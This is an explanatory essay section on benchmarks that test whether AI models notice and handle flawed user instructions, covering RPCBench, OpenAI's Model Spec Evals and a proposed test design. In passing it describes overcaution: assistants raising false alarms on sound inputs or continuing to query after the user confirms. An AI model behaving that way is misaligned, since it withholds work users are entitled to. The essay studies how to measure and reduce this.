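*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) comes close to scoring the steps of a good flag separately. It tested 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books. In one, a user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't record type size. Three of the models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) graded the replies, including their own, on whether they detected the flaw, correctly identified its cause, and dealt with it well, for instance by asking a question or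 giving an answer that stated its conditions. The last two columns show the share of available marks each model earned on the flaws it detected.

| Model | Flaws detected | Identifying the cause | Dealing with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.6% | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.0% | 91% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 89% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59.1% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.1% | 55% | 52% |
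| Average of all 11 | 51.5% | 84% | 79% |

Except for the two old Llama models in the test, models that detected a flaw usually identified what was wrong and responded sensibly. A single score would have hidden this, and might have led a developer to work on the wording of flags when the model was missing too many flaws.

Vague requests account for part of the low detection rate. Models flagged only 10% of them, compared with 63% of requests that contradicted themselves or the available information. As with the database questions, many users would have been happy with a reasonable guess at what they had left out.

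The researchers also gave the models sound versions of 400 requests. The models flagged 0.55% of these by mistake and detected 49% of the flaws in the matching faulty versions. If 1% of requests were faulty, about half of the flags would be right, which is far better than for most of the detectors described so far. The artificial requests may have improved these results, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them and the researchers acknowledge that traces of those models' style may remain.

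Removing details unrelated to the flaw from 400 items raised the average score for the whole process by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test made of short, tidy inputs will therefore overstate how well models handle a long email thread or a cluttered folder.

OpenAI's test covers far more kinds of behaviour in much less depth. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 specific points in the company's Model Spec. For each prompt, GPT-5 Thinking reads the rules, the conversation and a short note on what would count as compliance, then grades the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

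The test averages fewer than three prompts per point, so it can't measure how often a model handles any one kind of mistake correctly. At its release it also had no tasks that had the model act as an agent, so it couldn't show whether a model would pause before sending a contract or deleting a file. OpenAI measures such behaviour with internal tests. GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader, had the highest overall score, 89%. That may be a coincidence, but Orbis found that GPT-5.2 graded OpenAI's models more generously than other judges did.

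Guo and Wolfe wrote good and bad replies to each prompt, had people label them, and checked that the grading notes led to the same verdicts. This check would be worth copying in any test of flagging, because without it the notes could easily produce wrong verdicts. For example, they could lead a grader to fail a reply in which the assistant corrects an instruction and tells the user it has done so.

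### A better test

A good test would use pairs, as the mechanics study did, and also vary the stakes. The researcher's request about the Hartley survey provides four test items from one situation.

| What the folder contains | "Summarise the Hartley survey" | "Delete the Hartley survey" |
|---|---|---|
| A Hartley survey | Summarises it without a flag | Deletes it without asking which one she means |
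| A Hartney survey and a Hadley survey | Summarises the likelier one and names it | Asks which one she means |

A model that asked in all four cases would look careful if the tester used only the bottom right cell. A model that always made its best guess and said so would do well on summaries but would sooner or later delete the wrong data. The test shouldn't tell the model how serious each error would be, because judging the stakes is part of the task. Kalai and colleagues recommend giving the model this information for factual questions, but they acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be.

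Misaddressed messages need their own test items, since no published test seems to cover them. Some should be obviously misaddressed, like the lunch order. Others should resemble the assistant's usual work, such as a note to a colleague about a bug in the same project. Each needs to be paired with a similar message that is meant for the assistant. A few should contain private information, so the tester can check whether the assistant repeats it later.

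The test should score recognition, reporting and action separately. These are possible results for the sales manager's instruction to "do send" the contract:

| What the assistant does | Recognition | Reporting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the contract without comment | No | No | Wrong |
| Mentions the missing "not" in its reasoning, then sends the contract | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Tells him that the instruction contradicts itself, but sends the contract anyway | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
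| Mentions the missing "not" in its reasoning, holds the contract back and replies "Understood" | Yes | No | Right |
| Holds the contract back and tells him how it read the instruction | Yes | Yes | Right |

The tester can score the action by looking in a simulated outbox, without relying on a model's judgment. When a program reads the output, the tester should look for a report of the fault in the status field as well as in the prose. The score for recognition is the least certain of the three, since a model may notice a fault and write nothing about it.

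Pairs can't show how an assistant would behave when mistakes are rare, so the test also needs a long run of ordinary inputs with a few faulty ones mixed in. Most of the effort should go into the sound inputs, because a low false alarm rate is hard to measure on a small sample. If a model raises 2 false alarms on 400 sound inputs, its true rate could be anywhere from 0.06% to 1.8%. With 55 false alarms on 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.4% to 0.7%. The ordinary inputs should include dialect, second-language English and fiction, and testers should calculate a separate false alarm rate for each group of writers.

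Some test items should continue after the flag, because a test that ends with the model's first reply can't show whether it keeps arguing once the user has answered. If the programmer replies that she did want the lunch order as test data, the assistant should save it and not query the next one. If the head of personnel confirms that she meant "do share", the assistant should share the file.

The people who run the test should keep some items private, because a developer could otherwise train a model to recognize them. Developers may also not care about the results. Kalai and colleagues observe that special tests for invented answers rarely appear on the leaderboards that companies compete on, and they recommend changing the popular tests instead. The same could work for mistaken inputs. A well-known coding test could include a few tasks whose descriptions have lost a "not", and give a point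 to a model that asks about the apparent mistake before writing any code.
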